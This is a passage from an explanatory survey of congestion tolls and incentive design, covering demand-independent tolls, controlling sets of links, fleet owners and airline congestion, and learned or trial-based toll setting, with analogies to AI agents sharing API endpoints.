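| Network with two origin-destination pairs, given set | NP-hard | Hoefer and colleagues |
| General network, at most k tolls anywhere | NP-hard, even to within a constant factor | Harks and colleagues |

### Tolls that stay right when demand changes

Suppose the operator of A (delay 10) and B (delay equal to load) expects 2.5 units of traffic. At the optimum, all of it uses B, and the marginal-cost toll on B is 2.5. If 10 units arrive instead and the toll stays at 2.5, 7.5 of them use B and the social cost is 81.25, compared with 75 at the optimum.

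Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, use a scaled-down version of this example and point out that a single fixed toll is right at every level of demand. At the scale used here, that toll is 5. When demand is below 5, the delay and toll on B total less than 10, so everyone uses B, which is optimal. When demand is higher, the toll keeps the load on B at 5, which is also optimal.

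Such tolls exist in any network where every delay function has the form

c(x) = t + a · x^β,

with the same power β throughout. The delay at zero load, t, and the steepness, a, can differ from one resource to another. At the optimum, users should compare resources by c(x) + x · c′(x), their own delay plus the harm to others. For these functions, that sum is t + (β + 1) · a · x^β. Dividing it by β + 1 gives

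a · x^β + t/(β + 1) = c(x) − t · β/(β + 1).

The right-hand side is the ordinary delay minus a fixed amount. If the operator pays each user that amount as a subsidy, users compare resources exactly as they should at any load. With linear delays, the subsidy is half of t.

The operator can often charge tolls instead of paying users. On parallel endpoints, paying users 5 to use A has the same effect as charging 5 on B, since everyone uses one or the other. In general, the operator can set each endpoint's toll to β/(β + 1) times the difference between the highest t and that endpoint's t. Endpoints with the same t then have the same toll, and if all endpoints have the same t, none needs a toll. This is why, when B and C were the only endpoints, a toll could only do harm.

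Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that tolls without subsidies are enough if the network has no loops that a user could travel around. A software pipeline in which jobs never go back to an earlier stage meets this condition. In other networks, some links may need a subsidy, but if all traffic has the same origin and destination, the operator can choose the charges so that it never loses money overall.

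The queueing delay formula, 1/(μ − x), doesn't have the required form. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that for any smooth, rising delay function c(x) outside the family, with x · c(x) strictly convex, there is a pair of endpoints for which no fixed toll is right at every demand. One endpoint has delay c(x), and the other has c(x) plus a constant.

The loss from an outdated toll can still be small. Suppose two servers can each handle 10 requests a second, but the second is farther away and adds 0.3 seconds to each request. It is best to start using the distant server when demand passes 5 requests a second, and at that point the right toll on the near server is 0.2 seconds. At 16.1 requests a second, the right toll is 0.27 seconds. If the operator leaves it at 0.2, the total delay for the requests arriving each second is 10.71 seconds instead of 10.66. With no toll it would be 11.33,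 so the outdated toll achieves more than 90% of the possible saving.

These tolls allow for changes in demand but not in the delays themselves. If A slows, a toll of 5 on B is too low. In a larger network, the operator may also need to put tolls on different resources when delays change.

### Enough tolls to produce any division of traffic

Klimm and Matuschke ask how many links an operator must be able to charge on to adapt whenever conditions change. They say a set of links controls a network if charges on those links can turn any possible division of traffic into an equilibrium, for any delay functions that never fall as load rises. With such a set, the operator may have to recalculate the charges, but it never needs to charge on another link.

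Their main theorem is that a set of links controls the network exactly when watching those links is enough to work out the load on every other link. The theorem holds whenever the cost function is convex and the set of possible states is convex, meaning that every mixture of two possible states is also possible. A continuum game with one origin and one destination meets both conditions if delays never fall as load rises, because its cost function is the potential, which is then convex.

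The loads on a controlling set of links must determine the whole division of traffic. Suppose two different divisions put the same load on every link in the set. Charges on those links then add the same amount to the potential of both. If the first has a higher potential without charges, it still does with them. Equilibria occur at the minimum of the potential, so the first division can't be one.

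The other half of the proof shows that a set that reveals everything is enough:

1. Start from the division of traffic that the operator wants. Any small shift of traffic away from it changes the potential at a certain rate, which depends on the current delays.
2. If the watched links reveal everything, every possible shift changes the load on at least one of them. No shift can escape the charges.
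3. The operator can therefore choose charges that exactly cancel the change in the potential for every shift. This amounts to solving a set of linear equations, which always has a solution in this case.
4. The potential is convex, so a point where no small shift changes it is a minimum. The desired division is therefore an equilibrium.

#### Counting the links

In a network, traffic that enters a point must also leave it. So if total demand stays the same, any change in how traffic is divided shifts it around one or more loops, with more traffic on some links of a loop and less on others. Links can form a loop whatever their direction. For example, two parallel endpoints form a loop because traffic can move from one to the other.

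If the unwatched links contain a loop, traffic can shift around it without changing the load on any watched link. So the unwatched links must not contain one. In a connected network with |V| points, the largest set of links without a loop is a spanning tree, which has |V| − 1 links. If there are |E| links and each lies on some route, the smallest controlling set therefore has

|E| − (|V| − 1) = |E| − |V| + 1

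links. Links that no traffic could ever use don't count.

With m parallel endpoints, the network is two points joined by m links, so the operator needs to charge on m − 1 of them. The last endpoint gets whatever load the others don't take. If a job passes through several stages, the operator can leave one option free at each stage. For example, three model endpoints followed by four test runners need 2 + 3 = 5 charges.

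The formula assumes that total traffic is fixed. If agents can also stay away, that choice acts as an extra link with no charge, so the operator must be able to charge on all m parallel endpoints.

Braess's network has five links and four points, so it needs 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 tolls. Eight of the ten possible pairs of links work. Charging on both model endpoints fails because their loads don't determine how much of the fast endpoint's output goes through the converter. Charging on both runners fails for a similar reason.

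In that network, a single toll of 1/2 on the converter was enough to reach the optimum at any volume of traffic. But if the delay on the slow runner rises from 1 to 1.2, one unit of traffic has the following social cost.

| Tolls | Social cost |
|---|---|
| None | 2.000 |
| 0.5 on the converter, as before | 1.600 |
| 0.55 on the converter, the best single toll there | 1.595 |
| 0.6 on the converter and 0.1 on the slow endpoint | 1.590 |

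A toll on the converter alone can't produce the new optimum, because it can't change how the remaining traffic divides between the other two routes. The second toll restores control but in this case reduces the social cost by only about 0.3%.

Full control can also take thousands of tolls. Harks and colleagues used one test network that covers Switzerland, with 2,210 points and 6,334 roads. If every road lies on a possible route, fully controlling the traffic between even one pair of places would take tolls on 4,125 roads, or 65% of the total. Most operators don't need to produce every possible division of traffic, and the experiments with small sets of tolls suggest they can gain a lot with far fewer.

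Klimm and Matuschke show that the same links are still enough when traffic has several origins and destinations, if every link lies on a loop that a user could travel around, as in real road networks. The operator must be able to charge each type of traffic a different toll on the same link. An API provider could do this if it can tell a request's traffic type from the customer's account.

#### Installation costs

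Some resources are harder to charge for than others, perhaps because the operator would first have to negotiate with another company. Klimm and Matuschke show that an efficient algorithm can find the cheapest controlling set when each link has its own installation cost. The operator can go through the links from the most expensive to the cheapest, leave each one free unless it would form a loop with links already left free, and install charges on the rest.

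Suppose the installation costs in Braess's network are 5 for the fast endpoint, 4 for the slow endpoint, 3 for the slow runner, 2 for the fast runner and 1 for the converter. The method leaves the first three untolled. The fast runner and the converter would each complete a loop with those three, so the operator installs tolls on both, for a total cost of 3.

The minimum tollbooth problem, which is to find the fewest tolls for one target, is NP-hard. Planning for every possible target is easier because a controlling set depends only on how the links connect, whereas the smallest set for one optimum also depends on the delays at that optimum.

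The calculation also assumes that adding a toll doesn't change the resource. Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Strategic Infrastructure Design via Multi-Agent Congestion Games with Joint Placement and Pricing*, consider a planner who decides how many electric-vehicle chargers to build at each site and what to charge for using them. This problem is NP-hard. On test networks, their approximate method reduced the social cost by 10–40% compared with optimizing only the placement or only the prices.

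#### Why control can require subsidies

The count of |E| − |V| + 1 allows for negative tolls, which pay agents to use a resource. In the example with 20 agents and three endpoints, the operator can control traffic by setting tolls on any two endpoints. If it sets them on B and C, the optimum requires a toll of 5 on each. If it can set them only on A and B, it must hold C to five units without a toll there, so it has to pay 5 to each of the ten units on A, or 50 in total.

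Subsidies cost money and may attract requests that nobody needs, though the model excludes this second effect by holding demand fixed. An operator can avoid subsidies by making it possible to charge on all m parallel endpoints. For any given target, it then sets a zero charge on the slowest endpoint in use and positive charges on the faster ones, so it still collects tolls on at most m − 1 endpoints.

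Charging on every link still can't give full control if some delays fall as load rises, for instance because a service answers faster once its cache is full. The potential is then not convex, and Klimm and Matuschke prove that some divisions of traffic can't be made its minimum by any fixed charges.

#### Finite numbers of agents

In a finite game, the possible states are separate points, so a mixture of two states may not itself be a possible state. The operator can then learn the whole state by watching a set of resources without gaining control over it.

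Klimm and Matuschke's counterexample can be restated as a choice by two agents of different sizes. Agent 1 sends one request a second and agent 2 sends two. Each can use either a shared endpoint or its own server. The load on the shared endpoint is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the operator can always tell from the load who is using it. If the operator wants only agent 1 there, and agent 1 finds its own server better by 5 per request, the operator must pay at least 5 per request to attract it. But if agent 2 was indifferent between its options, the same payment attracts agent 2 as well. No single price per request attracts only agent 1, so the operator would need to charge the two agents differently.

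The problem doesn't arise when all agents have the same size, origin and destination, and the operator can charge on a set that would control the continuum game. Joining the points of the finite potential with straight lines gives a convex function. Charges that make the target minimize this function over all divisions of traffic, including fractional ones, also make it the minimum over divisions into whole agents. The target is then an equilibrium, although there may be others.

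A single agent choosing a route can need far fewer charges than a continuum of agents, because it either uses a link or doesn't. Watching is again equivalent to control in this case, since large enough charges and subsidies can rule out every other route. In networks without directed loops, charges on k links can be enough for one agent where a continuum needs as many as k(k + 1)/2, for example three instead of six. But finding the smallest set for one agent is NP-hard, even in these networks. In networks with directed loops, even checking whether a proposed set is enough is NP-hard.

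## When one owner runs many agents, 2002–2023

The standard toll charges each agent for the delay it causes all the others, whoever owns them. But a company that runs 500 agents on one endpoint already bears much of that delay, because its agents slow one another down. If it schedules them to keep their combined delay low, it takes this part of the harm into account without a toll, which economists call internalizing the harm. A toll that charges for this harm too makes the company use the endpoint too little.

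A fleet owner is a person or firm that runs many agents and counts their joint cost. Suppose a fleet owner has a load of b on a resource whose total load is x. If it adds a little traffic, it bears the delay of the new traffic, c(x), plus the slowdown of its existing traffic, b · c′(x). The slowdown of everybody's existing traffic is x · c′(x), so the toll needs to cover only the difference:

t = (x − b) · c′(x).

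The formula gives roughly the standard toll for an owner with a single tiny agent, where b is close to zero, and no toll for an owner with all the traffic, where b equals x. Economists worked it out for airlines and later studied fleets of driverless cars. Applying it to AI agents is an inference from their models.

### Ten agents with two owners

In the earlier example, endpoint A has a delay of 10 and endpoint B's delay equals its load, x. Suppose two owners have five agents each and can divide their work between the endpoints in any proportion. Without a toll, each owner adds work to B until the delay there plus the extra delay that added work causes to its own load on B, b, reaches 10, so x + b = 10. The owners are alike, so b is half of x, and x is about 6.67. The total delay is 77.8, much closer to the optimum of 75 than the 100 that a continuum of independent agents would reach.

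The standard toll at the optimum is 5. If both owners pay it, use of B falls to 3.33 and the social cost is again 77.8. Use of B is then as far below the optimum as it would be above it without a toll. At the optimum each owner has 2.5 units on B, so the right toll is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

| Number of equal owners | Load on B without a toll | Social cost without a toll | Social cost with a toll of 5 | Right toll |
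|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75 | 81.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 4.5 |
| Continuum | 10 | 100 | 75 | 5 |

With five or more equal owners, the standard toll does little damage. Ownership matters most when one or two owners dominate a resource.

### What airlines showed

Airports are an example of one owner running many agents. United and American each operated around 40% of the flights at Chicago O'Hare in the early 2000s, and Delta operated over 70% of those at Atlanta. Brueckner (2002), in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, showed that an airline with an airport to itself internalizes all the congestion there, while competing airlines internalize only the delays they impose on their own flights. Airlines also internalize their own passengers' lost time, because they have to lower fares when delays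 get worse.

Brueckner (2002) extends the result to networks with hubs in a follow-up, *Internalization of Airport Congestion*, and sets the toll at the full congestion damage from an extra flight times one minus the airline's share of flights. Each of four equal airlines would pay three quarters of the damage. At Atlanta, Delta would have paid less than 30% of the damage, and an airline with a handful of flights would have paid nearly all of it. Charging the dominant firm least is hard to defend in public, and Brueckner calls such tolls "a political non-starter" in the lecture *The Economics of Airport Congestion*.

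Researchers disagree about whether large airlines internalize their delays. Among the 25 most congested US airports, Brueckner found fewer delays where a few airlines operated most of the flights, other things being equal. Mayer and Sinai found the same in data on individual flights. But in hourly schedules at hubs, Daniel and Harback found flights bunched too closely for an airline trying to limit its own delays. They concluded that hub airlines schedule each flight without regard to the delays it causes their other flights, because small competitors would take any runway time they gave up. In a model where the large airline anticipates this, everyone should pay the full toll.

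Van Dender (2007), in *Market structure and internalization of congestion in air transportation*, finds that two large airlines sharing a runway with low-cost carriers still internalize some of their own congestion. They internalize less of it when the low-cost carriers' passengers respond more readily to shorter delays.

### When independent users refill the gap

The same thing can happen on shared endpoints. Suppose 20 units of traffic choose between A and B, and one fleet owns 8 of them. The fleet moves all its work to A to avoid slowing itself down on B. Independent agents then fill B until its delay is 10 again, and the social cost stays at 200, the same as with no fleet. Only a fleet with more than half the traffic lowers the social cost, because too few independent agents remain to fill B. With 14 units, the fleet keeps 2 on B alongside the 6 independent ones, and the social cost falls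 to 184.

*On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) proves that such thresholds exist in some networks with one origin and one destination. On parallel routes, under the paper's assumptions about delays, a larger fleet never raises the price of anarchy.

The fleet of 8 should get no discount. Its load on B is zero, so the formula gives it the same full toll of 5 as everyone else, and that toll produces the optimum of 175. An owner's discount depends on its load on the tolled resource, which can differ greatly from its share of all traffic.

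With several origins and destinations, coordination can raise the social cost. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) retells an example by Cominetti and colleagues in which an owner and an equally large group of independent users share one congestible link, and each side also has its own alternative. The social cost is 3.89, but it would be 3.8 if the owner's traffic acted independently. The owner sends less traffic over the shared link, and the independent users fill the freed capacity.

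### Driverless fleets that sell trips

A fleet owner that sells its service has another reason to depart from the optimum. *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets* (Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi, 2023) models a single company whose cars share two identical lanes with independent travelers. People differ in how much they mind delay. If everyone travels, it is best to put about 61% in one lane and the 39% who mind delay most in the other, which then moves faster.

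A company that carries everyone puts 79% of them in the slow lane instead. It makes the slow lane worse than it should be because it can charge more for the fast lane when the difference in speed is greater. The company accounts for congestion only as far as it affects profit, so zero is the wrong toll even though the company owns all the traffic. If everyone travels but the company carries at most half of them, independent travelers move to whichever lane is faster until both are equally fast, much as they refilled endpoint B.

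Boffa and colleagues derive the best taxes for two extreme cases. If all travelers are independent, the charge in each lane reflects the delay a traveler causes. If the company carries everyone, it pays a tax per trip that rises with the number of travelers in the lane, which makes the slow lane more expensive to use. In some cases it also receives a subsidy so that it doesn't price too many people out of traveling. The subsidy can exceed the tax, and Boffa and colleagues suggest recovering the money through a fixed license fee. An AI company that sells fast and slow tiers of service on its own servers is in a similar position, though nobody has fitted the model to one.

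### Owners who understand the toll

A large owner can also influence the toll. *Manipulable Congestion Tolls* (Brueckner and Verhoef, 2009) considers a regulator that can't calculate the optimum and instead applies the formula (x − b) · c′(x) to the traffic it expects, adjusting the toll until the toll and the traffic are consistent. This works if owners treat the toll as a given price. But they may work out the formula after seeing the toll change a few times, or the law may require the regulator to publish it. An owner that knows the formula has a reason to cut its use further, because a lower load reduces the toll on its remaining traffic.

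If delay rises in a straight line with load, the owner can't gain by cutting its use to lower its toll. The toll is the other owners' load times a constant slope, and neither depends on the owner's own use. If the delay curve gets steeper as load grows, cutting use lowers the slope and therefore the toll.

The effect can be large near capacity. The table uses the steep curve from earlier, where B's delay is 10 · (x/10)¹⁰, and again assumes two owners who have five units each and act alike.

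| Toll on B | Load on B | Social cost | Each owner's toll bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 30.3 | 0 |
| Fixed at 4.5, the right value at the optimum | 7.9 | 28.5 | 17.9 |
| (x − b) · c′(x), with owners who know the formula | 7.0 | 31.7 | 5.3 |
| Brueckner and Verhoef's rule | 7.9 | 28.5 | 3.6 |

When the owners exploit the formula, the toll does more harm than good. A fixed toll avoids this problem, but the operator must know the optimum to set it. If the operator relies on the owners to report their costs, they can mislead it.

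Brueckner and Verhoef therefore propose a rule that owners may know in full. Each owner pays a total of

T = (x − b) · [c(x) − c(x − b)],

which is the whole increase in the other owners' delay due to its presence. The owner's own delay plus this bill equals the total delay on the resource, minus an amount it can't influence. Whatever lowers its own cost, counting its delays elsewhere, therefore lowers the social cost by the same amount. For an owner with one whole agent, b = 1 and the rule becomes the toll derived earlier for finite games.

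The operator may prefer to publish one price per unit for everyone. For two equal owners and a delay of αx^θ, Brueckner and Verhoef find that the price should be αx^θ · θ/(2 + θ). If the delay is simply x, this is x/3, or 1.67 at the optimum instead of 2.5. The price can be lower because the owners know that adding traffic raises it, which also deters them. If the owners differ in size or costs, no such formula works in general, although the operator can design one for a particular optimum it already knows.

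Tolls for large owners also raise less money. When users are small and the road is the best size, the standard toll raises exactly enough to pay for the road, provided that building costs rise in proportion to capacity and doubling both traffic and capacity leaves delays unchanged. In the straight-line example, the standard toll raises 25, the right toll for two owners raises 12.5, and the right toll for one owner raises nothing. An operator with a few large customers would need another way to pay for its servers, such as a fixed fee.

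### Knowing who owns which agent

The formula gives different owners different tolls, which an operator can charge only if it can tell the owners apart. In *Existence of anonymous link tolls for system optimum on networks*, Yang and Zhang (2008) prove that a network with large firms and independent users also has tolls that are the same for everyone and make the optimum an equilibrium.

If one owner has eight of the ten units and another has two, a uniform toll of 2 on B works. The small owner puts both its units on B, and the large owner puts three there. If two owners have five units each, the uniform toll is 2.5, and if one owner has all ten, it is zero. The operator can charge everyone the same toll, but it needs to know how ownership is divided to choose the amount.

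*Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) shows that an operator can efficiently find tolls that lead large owners to a chosen division of traffic, if such tolls exist, by trying a series of tolls and observing the equilibrium under each. The method assumes that each set of tolls has only one equilibrium, and the operator has to specify how much traffic each owner should send on each link.

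#### Splitting and merging accounts

An API provider sees accounts, which may not match owners. Even without a toll, an owner can gain by dividing its traffic among independent deputies. Wan proves that on two parallel routes, this may lower the owner's cost but never lowers the social cost or anyone else's cost. The deputies crowd onto the faster route, and other owners respond by leaving it. The other owners can't detect the split because they see only the load.

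Owner-specific tolls give owners another reason to merge accounts, because an owner's toll falls as its load rises. The next table shows this for the straight-line example with two owners of five units. The figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has tested them on AI fleets.

| Accounts | Toll on B | First owner's delay plus toll | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each owner | 2.5 | 43.8 | 75 |
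| Both owners share one account but act separately | 0 | 38.9 | 77.8 |
| First owner uses two independent accounts, and the operator doesn't adjust the toll | 2.5 | 43.0 | 75.4 |

Sharing an account saves each owner far more than splitting does. Splitting benefits an owner here only because the toll stays at 2.5. Under Brueckner and Verhoef's rule, an owner that splits its account and uses the resource as before never pays less, provided delay rises at a constant or increasing rate with use. The main danger is therefore a reseller or buying group that pools many customers under one account to get a large owner's lower toll, while each customer still ignores the delay it causes the others.

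A real merger is harmless in this example if the operator notices it and removes the toll. When the two owners jointly schedule all ten units, the right toll is zero and the social cost is 75. If the operator keeps charging 2.5, only 3.75 units use B and the social cost rises to 76.6. Groups that choose jointly can also form without a formal merger. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) describes 15 vehicles, ten of which become autonomous and reconsider their routes. No driver would gain by switching alone, but several vehicles may gain by switching together.

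*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) develops a theory for detecting such fleets. A fleet may aim to minimize its own travel time, minimize everyone's travel time, or maximize other drivers' travel time. A discount makes no sense for a fleet that aims to slow other drivers, because it would use the discount to delay them more.

Even a correct list of owners doesn't show whether each one coordinates its agents. The eleven coding agents from earlier shared one API key and still interfered with each other. A company that lets its agents send requests whenever they are ready behaves like many small users, and a low toll wouldn't stop it from overloading the endpoint. One language-model agent serving all users was found to do better than separate agents, which also suggests that joint scheduling matters more than who owns the account.

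#### Tradable permits

Brueckner's lecture describes a way to avoid owner-specific prices. The airport hands out a fixed number of takeoff and landing slots, and airlines trade them. An airline that buys a slot knows that another must give one up, so the total number of flights and the delay stay the same. Large and small airlines therefore value a slot the same way, and trading leads to the optimum. If the airport instead sells as many slots as airlines want at one price, large airlines buy too few and small ones too many.

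In the ten-agent example, the operator would issue permits for five units on B. The permits would trade at 5, the difference between A's delay of 10 and B's delay of 5, regardless of how the ten units were divided between owners. The operator would no longer need to know who owns which agent, but it would have to choose the number of permits correctly. An owner large enough to move the permit price could still manipulate it, as Brueckner and Verhoef note about large polluters in pollution permit markets.

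## Setting tolls without knowing the delays, for agents that learn, 1999–2026

Most of the tolls described so far require the operator to know how delay rises with load, and the proofs assume that agents already know which option is best for them. Many software agents have to learn this by trial and error. Whoever trains them can build a toll into their training signal, while an operator that can't train them can try different tolls and observe how the load changes.

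### Rewarding routers for their effect on the network

Routers usually forward each packet of data along the route that is quickest for that packet. In 1999, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, instead trained simulated routers in which each learner learned to keep a score low. The score was the total delay in the network minus what the total would be without that learner's own traffic. Researchers now call such a score a difference reward.

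An agent on a resource with load k has a score of k · c(k) − (k − 1) · c(k − 1). As shown earlier for finite games, this equals the agent's own delay plus the marginal-cost toll. In the example with ten agents, the fifth agent on endpoint B has a score of 25 − 16 = 9, which is a delay of 5 plus a toll of 4. An agent trained on this score chooses as if it paid the toll, though no money changes hands.

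Wolpert and colleagues gave all routers sending traffic to the same destination a shared score. In two small networks, routers that always had accurate information about the quickest route produced about 12.5% more delay than the optimum. Routers that had the same information but used the new score reached the optimum. Routers that had to estimate the score from local observations closed about 36% of the gap between those two results. As a precaution, these routers chose at random between the route they estimated to be best and the ordinary quickest one, which may have reduced their improvement.

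In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, an older paper posted in 2011, Wolpert and Tumer describe tolls as a special case of replacing each agent's goal with one that serves the whole system. They also warn that minimizing the delay of current traffic can be a mistake, because today's routing decisions affect later traffic.

A simpler signal is the total delay. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025; work from about 2001) gave every router the same reward, based on the trip times of all arriving packets. The routers learned to cooperate in several small networks, but in one with six routers they learned much faster once the reward included a penalty for sending packets in circles. A shared total is hard to learn from because it mixes every agent's effects. If four agents switch endpoints at once, each sees only the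 combined change. A difference reward leaves out delays that the agent doesn't affect.

Both signals need a designer who trains the agents. An API provider can't retrain its customers' agents, but it can charge them.

### Driverless cars that count the delay they cause

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trained simulated driverless cars on their own travel time plus the delay they caused others. The researchers measured that delay by rerunning the simulation without the car in question.

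In their first test, 22 drivers chose between a short route where they had to give way and a slightly longer one with priority. After 200 simulated days, all of them took the short route. Ten cars then became driverless and had to learn the routes again, using one of three standard algorithms. Cars trained only on their own travel time averaged 62–66 seconds, and the human drivers 64–70. When the reward included the delay to all other drivers, the averages fell to 58–59 seconds for the driverless cars and 51–52 for the humans.

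The added term helped the cars find the short route sooner. There was no bad incentive to correct here, because everyone taking that route was both the equilibrium and the optimum. The second test, on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, was closer to the usual problem because the equilibrium and the optimum differed. Ten of 111 vehicles were driverless. Counting the delay to everyone reduced total travel time from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, less than the typical variation between runs with selfish cars. Six of the ten driverless cars had shorter trips. This test gave the delay to others a much lower weight than the first one did, so it doesn't show how well a full toll would work.

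The reward also differed from a marginal-cost toll because Psarou and colleagues compressed each delay to a value between −1 and 1. A delay of 20 seconds counted for little more than one of 2 seconds, although it does ten times the harm. Rerunning the simulation also takes a lot of computation, because ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 combinations of choices, and each combination requires ten reruns.

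### Finding tolls by trial

An operator without a simulator can experiment on the real system. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* gives a trial-and-error method for this. The method, mentioned earlier for large owners, can also lead a continuum of agents to a target division of traffic.

The method treats the delay functions and the right tolls as unknown numbers. It starts with a region large enough to contain their true values, then repeats four steps:

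1. Take the guess at the center of the region, charge its tolls, and wait for the loads to settle. If they match the target, stop.
2. Otherwise, check whether the guessed tolls would produce the target if the guessed delays were right.
3. Whatever the answer, find two routes whose costs the guess compares wrongly, either at the target loads or at the observed ones. This gives an inequality that the true values satisfy and the guess doesn't.
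4. Discard the part of the region that violates the inequality, enclose the rest in a smaller region, and start again.

Suppose the operator guesses that endpoint A takes 8 and that B's delay equals its load. It wants five of ten units on B, so it sets a toll of 3 on B. In fact A takes 10, and the load on B settles at 7. If the guess were right, users of B would face a delay of 7 plus a toll of 3, for a total of 10, and would save 2 by moving to A. They stay, so A must take at least 3 longer than B does at a load of 7. The operator can discard every guess that violates this condition.

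When delays are linear, the method finds exact tolls, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the network. When delays are higher-degree polynomials, it comes as close to the target as the operator wants. The operator can also forbid tolls on certain links or limit what any user pays. Large systems can require many trials under any method, because even with parallel endpoints, the number of trials needed can be roughly proportional to the number of endpoints.

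The operator still has to know the target, and the social optimum depends on the delay functions, which the operator doesn't know. So the method is most useful when the target comes from somewhere else, such as a rule that no server should run above 70% of capacity.

#### A simple rule for one toll

With a single toll, a much simpler rule can work. Suppose ten units of traffic, treated as a continuum, choose between A and B, and the operator wants a load of 5 on B. After each round, it raises the toll by η times the load above 5, or lowers it by η times the shortfall. With a toll of τ between 0 and 10, the load x settles at 10 − τ. The next load is therefore x − η · (x − 5), which gives

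next load − 5 = (1 − η) · (x − 5).

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − η. The table starts from a toll of 4, which leaves 6 units on B.

| Step η | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 7.25 | 1.63 | 10 |

A step above 1 overshoots, and a step above 2 makes the error grow until all the traffic is on one endpoint.

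The safe step depends on how steeply B's delay rises, because a small change in the toll moves a lot of traffic where delay is nearly flat. If the slope near the target is s, the factor becomes 1 − η/s, so the step has to be smaller than 2s. On the steep curve used earlier, 10 · (x/10)¹⁰, the slope is about 1.2 at the optimal load of 7.9 but only 0.02 at a load of 5. The largest safe step is therefore about 2.3 for a target of 7.9 and about 0.04 for a target of 5.

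### Tolls that follow the current load

In 2002 and 2005, the economist William Sandholm proposed a scheme that needs no target. The operator continuously charges the marginal-cost toll for the current load, while agents gradually move to cheaper options. The social cost then acts as the potential, so these moves keep lowering it. According to *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025), agents reach the optimum from any starting point. The operator only has to know how much harm one more user would cause at the current load.

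This depends on the toll changing as quickly as the load. Suppose instead that the operator sets each day's toll on B from the previous day's load, and all agents respond in full. If ten units use B one day, the next day's toll is 10 and everyone leaves. The toll then falls to zero and everyone returns. The social cost is 100 every day, the same as with no toll. Tao and colleagues describe a similar oscillation, called flapping, between two routers that share two links.

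#### When delay costs some agents more

The scheme can also fail if agents value time differently. Fujishima considers one unit of traffic and two identical routes, which for AI agents could be two endpoints. The delay on each route equals its load. A unit of delay costs half the agents 0.5 and the other half 1.5.

If each endpoint has half of each group, both have the same delay and toll, so no agent has a reason to move. This equilibrium has a social cost of 0.5. The optimum puts all the patient agents and a few impatient ones on one endpoint, which has a load of 7/12. The remaining impatient agents use the other endpoint, which is faster, and the social cost is 23/48, or about 0.479.

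The poor equilibrium is a saddle point. Agents move away from it after most small disturbances, but move towards it from certain starting states. A large population that begins by choosing at random starts almost exactly at one of these states. The loss in this example is only about 4%.

Fujishima's remedy uses less information about the current state. The operator knows how many agents of each type there are and can calculate the optimum, but it sees only the total load on each endpoint. It sets tolls as if each endpoint already had the optimal mix of users. In the optimum, six sevenths of the users of the slower endpoint are patient, so a unit of delay there costs an average of about 0.64, compared with 1.5 on the faster endpoint. With half the traffic on each, the tolls are 0.32 on the slower endpoint and 0.75 on the faster one, which breaks the deadlock.

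Fujishima proves that these tolls lead to the optimum when there are two groups of agents and two separate routes. The proof assumes that agents follow a standard learning rule, in which an option gains users in proportion to how much better than average it does. The proof doesn't cover larger networks, and the operator has to know the agents' values of time.

### Mistaken tolls and missing information

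Small errors in a toll usually raise the social cost only slightly. In the continuum example, the social cost is 75 + (x − 5)², where x is the load on B, and an error of ε in the toll on B changes x by ε. Setting the toll at 4 instead of 5 raises the social cost from 75 to 76. A toll of 2.5, half the correct size, still achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

In a finite game, a small enough error may have no effect, and Chiu and Ferguson (2025) prove in *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games* that it never creates a new equilibrium. In any state that isn't an equilibrium, some agent would gain by switching, and a sufficiently small change in tolls can't cancel that gain. Because there are finitely many states, a single margin of error is safe for all of them. With ten agents, for example, a fixed toll of 4.5 on B still produces the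 optimum if it is off by less than 0.5.

They tested larger errors on a simplified road network with 15 drivers and five routes. They started from the load-dependent tolls with the best worst-case guarantee and, for each level of error, drew 200 random sets of mistaken tolls.

| Largest error | Toll sets that created a new equilibrium | Highest price of anarchy | Average price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
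| 5% | 0% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 8% | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 30.5% | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 51.5% | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 1.58 | 1.31 |

The average hardly changes, but an individual operator can do worse than average. Chiu and Ferguson also compared guarantees over all games with straight-line delays. As errors in the estimates grew, the guarantee worsened faster for the best load-dependent toll than for the best fixed toll. This favors fixed tolls when estimates are poor, since their guarantee is only slightly worse when there are no errors.

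#### What is worth finding out

An operator that can't learn everything has to choose whether to study the resources or the users. Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, compared these options for networks with two parallel links and straight-line delays. In their model, users' sensitivity to tolls varies by a factor of up to ten. The toll is the marginal-cost toll multiplied by a constant, which the operator chooses using what it knows. The table gives upper limits on the price of anarchy.

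| Known about users' dislike of tolls | Operator sets each toll from that link's delay function alone | Operator knows the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Lowest and highest values | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Those and the average | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Every user's value | 1.14 | 1.00 |

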